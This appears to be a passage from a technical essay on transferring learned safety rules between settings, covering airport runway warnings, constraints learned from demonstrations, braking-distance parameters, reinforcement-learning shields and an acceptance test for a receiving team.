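The case in the first row needs no extra work. If the rules and some facts entail a warning at the first airport, the same rules and the corresponding facts entail one at the second, because the proof doesn't depend on which aircraft or runways the names refer to. Conclusions from missing facts are less reliable. If the second airport has no detector for aircraft on the extended area, the closed-world assumption makes the predicate for them false everywhere, so the extended-area rule never applies.

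This kind of transfer preserves the formula exactly, but the rule can give different warnings if the new system's detectors respond to different things. Suppose that two airports each have 1,000 landings, including 10 with an aircraft crossing in front and 150 with one waiting at the runway's edge. The first airport's `cross_runway` detector responds only to the crossing aircraft, while the second's also responds to the waiting aircraft. The same rule then gives 10 warnings at the first airport and 160 at the second, of which 150 are false. GAVEL's rules also moved between language models, but each model needed its own detectors.

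Correct verdicts don't prove that the meaning has stayed the same either, because the network may be using reasoning shortcuts. The second airport should therefore also test symbol correctness, which *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) defines as whether the symbols that a network passes to the rules match the true ones.

Moving the rules is also different from moving the method that learned them. Wang and colleagues say World2Rules can work in other fields once experts redefine the vocabulary. This seems reasonable, but a hospital or factory would be using the method to learn new rules from its own incidents.

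### Constraints from demonstrations

Researchers have tested reuse most directly with constraints learned from demonstrations, though many of these aren't written as readable rules. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) look for routes that score better on the demonstrator's objective than the route taken. If the demonstrator was trying to get the best score, any better route must have broken a constraint. From the safe and unsafe routes, the method works out a region that must be unsafe. This region may be only part of what is actually unsafe, so another team can treat it as dangerous but can't assume that everything outside it is safe. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) report that their learned constraints transferred to agents with different bodies or rewards. These constraints apply to each state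 and action separately, so they can't express a rule about the order of events.

The opposite problem is a constraint that forbids too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, warn that learned constraints tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do. A kitchen robot that watches someone make sandwiches could conclude that it must never touch the oven. They use demonstrations of several tasks to narrow the constraint, because an action that is safe in one task isn't always forbidden.

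Cho and colleagues compared their temporal formulas with five other methods, including the one by Kim and colleagues, in new simulated environments. The other methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except one method on one task, where it often got stuck at the start. The tasks all involved rules about time, which suited the temporal formulas. The formulas transferred fairly well. On a task where a roller had to press on a surface only between two points, no sampled run that obeyed the learned rule broke the true one.

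They still had to train a new policy for every new environment. On a real robot arm, which had to put a peg into holes tilted at angles not seen in the demonstrations, this took four hours per experiment. They also attached printed markers to the gripper, the hole and the peg so that a camera could find them. The robot succeeded at all three angles, but a factory that received only the formula would still have most of the work to do.

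*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) expresses constraints as a few alternative lists of conditions, which makes them easier to read. These constraints improved safety and performance in realistic driving scenarios. However, the paper concludes that transfer between domains needs substantial improvement, and that without it a team needs expert demonstrations in each new domain.

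### Numbers that belong to the old machine

A learned constraint can include the abilities of the system that produced it. Suppose a program learns from a car's behaviour that a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second must stay at least 20 metres from an obstacle. A vehicle with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. The car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, so it needs 400/20 = 20 metres. A lorry that brakes at 5 needs 40 metres. If it copies the car's rule, it hits the obstacle.

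The car's rule describes what *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) calls a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. For the car, this set depends on its brakes as well as on where the obstacle is. The receiving team is better off with the formula for d than with the number 20, because it can put in its own value for a.

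*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) applies a similar idea at run time. Its shield includes unknown quantities and starts with loose bounds on them. If the lorry's team knows only that a is between 4 and 10, it has to plan for 4 and keep 50 metres away. Once measurements have narrowed the range to between 4.8 and 5.2, about 42 metres is enough. The same shield can therefore protect agents in different environments, as long as each fits the proof's assumptions. As with other shields, the risk adds up over time, so a risk of one in 10,000 per episode gives a bound of 10% over 1,000 episodes.

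Shields that rely on fixed probabilities are harder to move. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out that most shields assume the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is known, which it seldom is. Their method estimates the probabilities from samples and plans for the worst case consistent with them. The shield has to be cautious when there are few samples, and the agent gets more reward as samples accumulate. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the same software built shields for a slippery floor and for a moving opponent, but each setting needed a new shield with its own model, safety property and threshold.

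Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) report in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that their shield handled differences such as those between simulation and reality without further training. This is promising, but the experiments used simple grid worlds, where far less can go wrong than on a road.

### An acceptance test for the receiving team

The second airport should set its pass marks before it sees any results. The numbers in this test are illustrative.

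1. Same facts, same verdicts. The first airport supplies the facts and verdicts from its old test cases, including the cases behind each repair. The second airport runs its copy on those facts, and every verdict must match. A mismatch means that somebody copied the rules wrongly or that the new executor works differently, for example by treating missing facts as unknown.
2. Definitions. Two local controllers separately label 50 borderline scenes using only the written definitions. If they disagree about an aircraft with its nose over the line, the definition needs more work.
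3. Predicates. The team compares each detector with labelled local scenes, including near misses such as aircraft waiting at the runway's edge. Sixty independent staged crossings without a miss would support a miss rate below about 5%, and the team needs 60 by day and another 60 at night.
4. Numbers. The team estimates every threshold, distance and probability again, and lists those that depend on local vehicles or sensors.
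5. Local hazards. The team lists dangers that the first airport didn't have and writes a case for each. If fuel trucks cross the second airport's runways, rules that mention only aircraft will fail here.
6. Deliberate faults. Somebody removes a `same_runway` fact or swaps two detectors without telling the testers. If the tests still pass, they aren't good enough.
7. Silent trial. For a month, the rules run on live traffic without alerting the controllers. The team traces every warning, and every incident that the rules missed, to one of the four kinds of fault.

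If the second airport trains a network on the rules instead of running them, some of the network's verdicts in step 1 may not match the rules' verdicts. The airport should measure the network's agreement with the rules separately on hazards and routine cases, then use the network's own verdicts in steps 5 and 7.

After a failure in step 3, the team can usually keep the rules and rebuild a detector. A failure in step 5 means the team needs a new rule. It should also send that rule to the first airport, where the same gap may exist but not yet have caused an accident.
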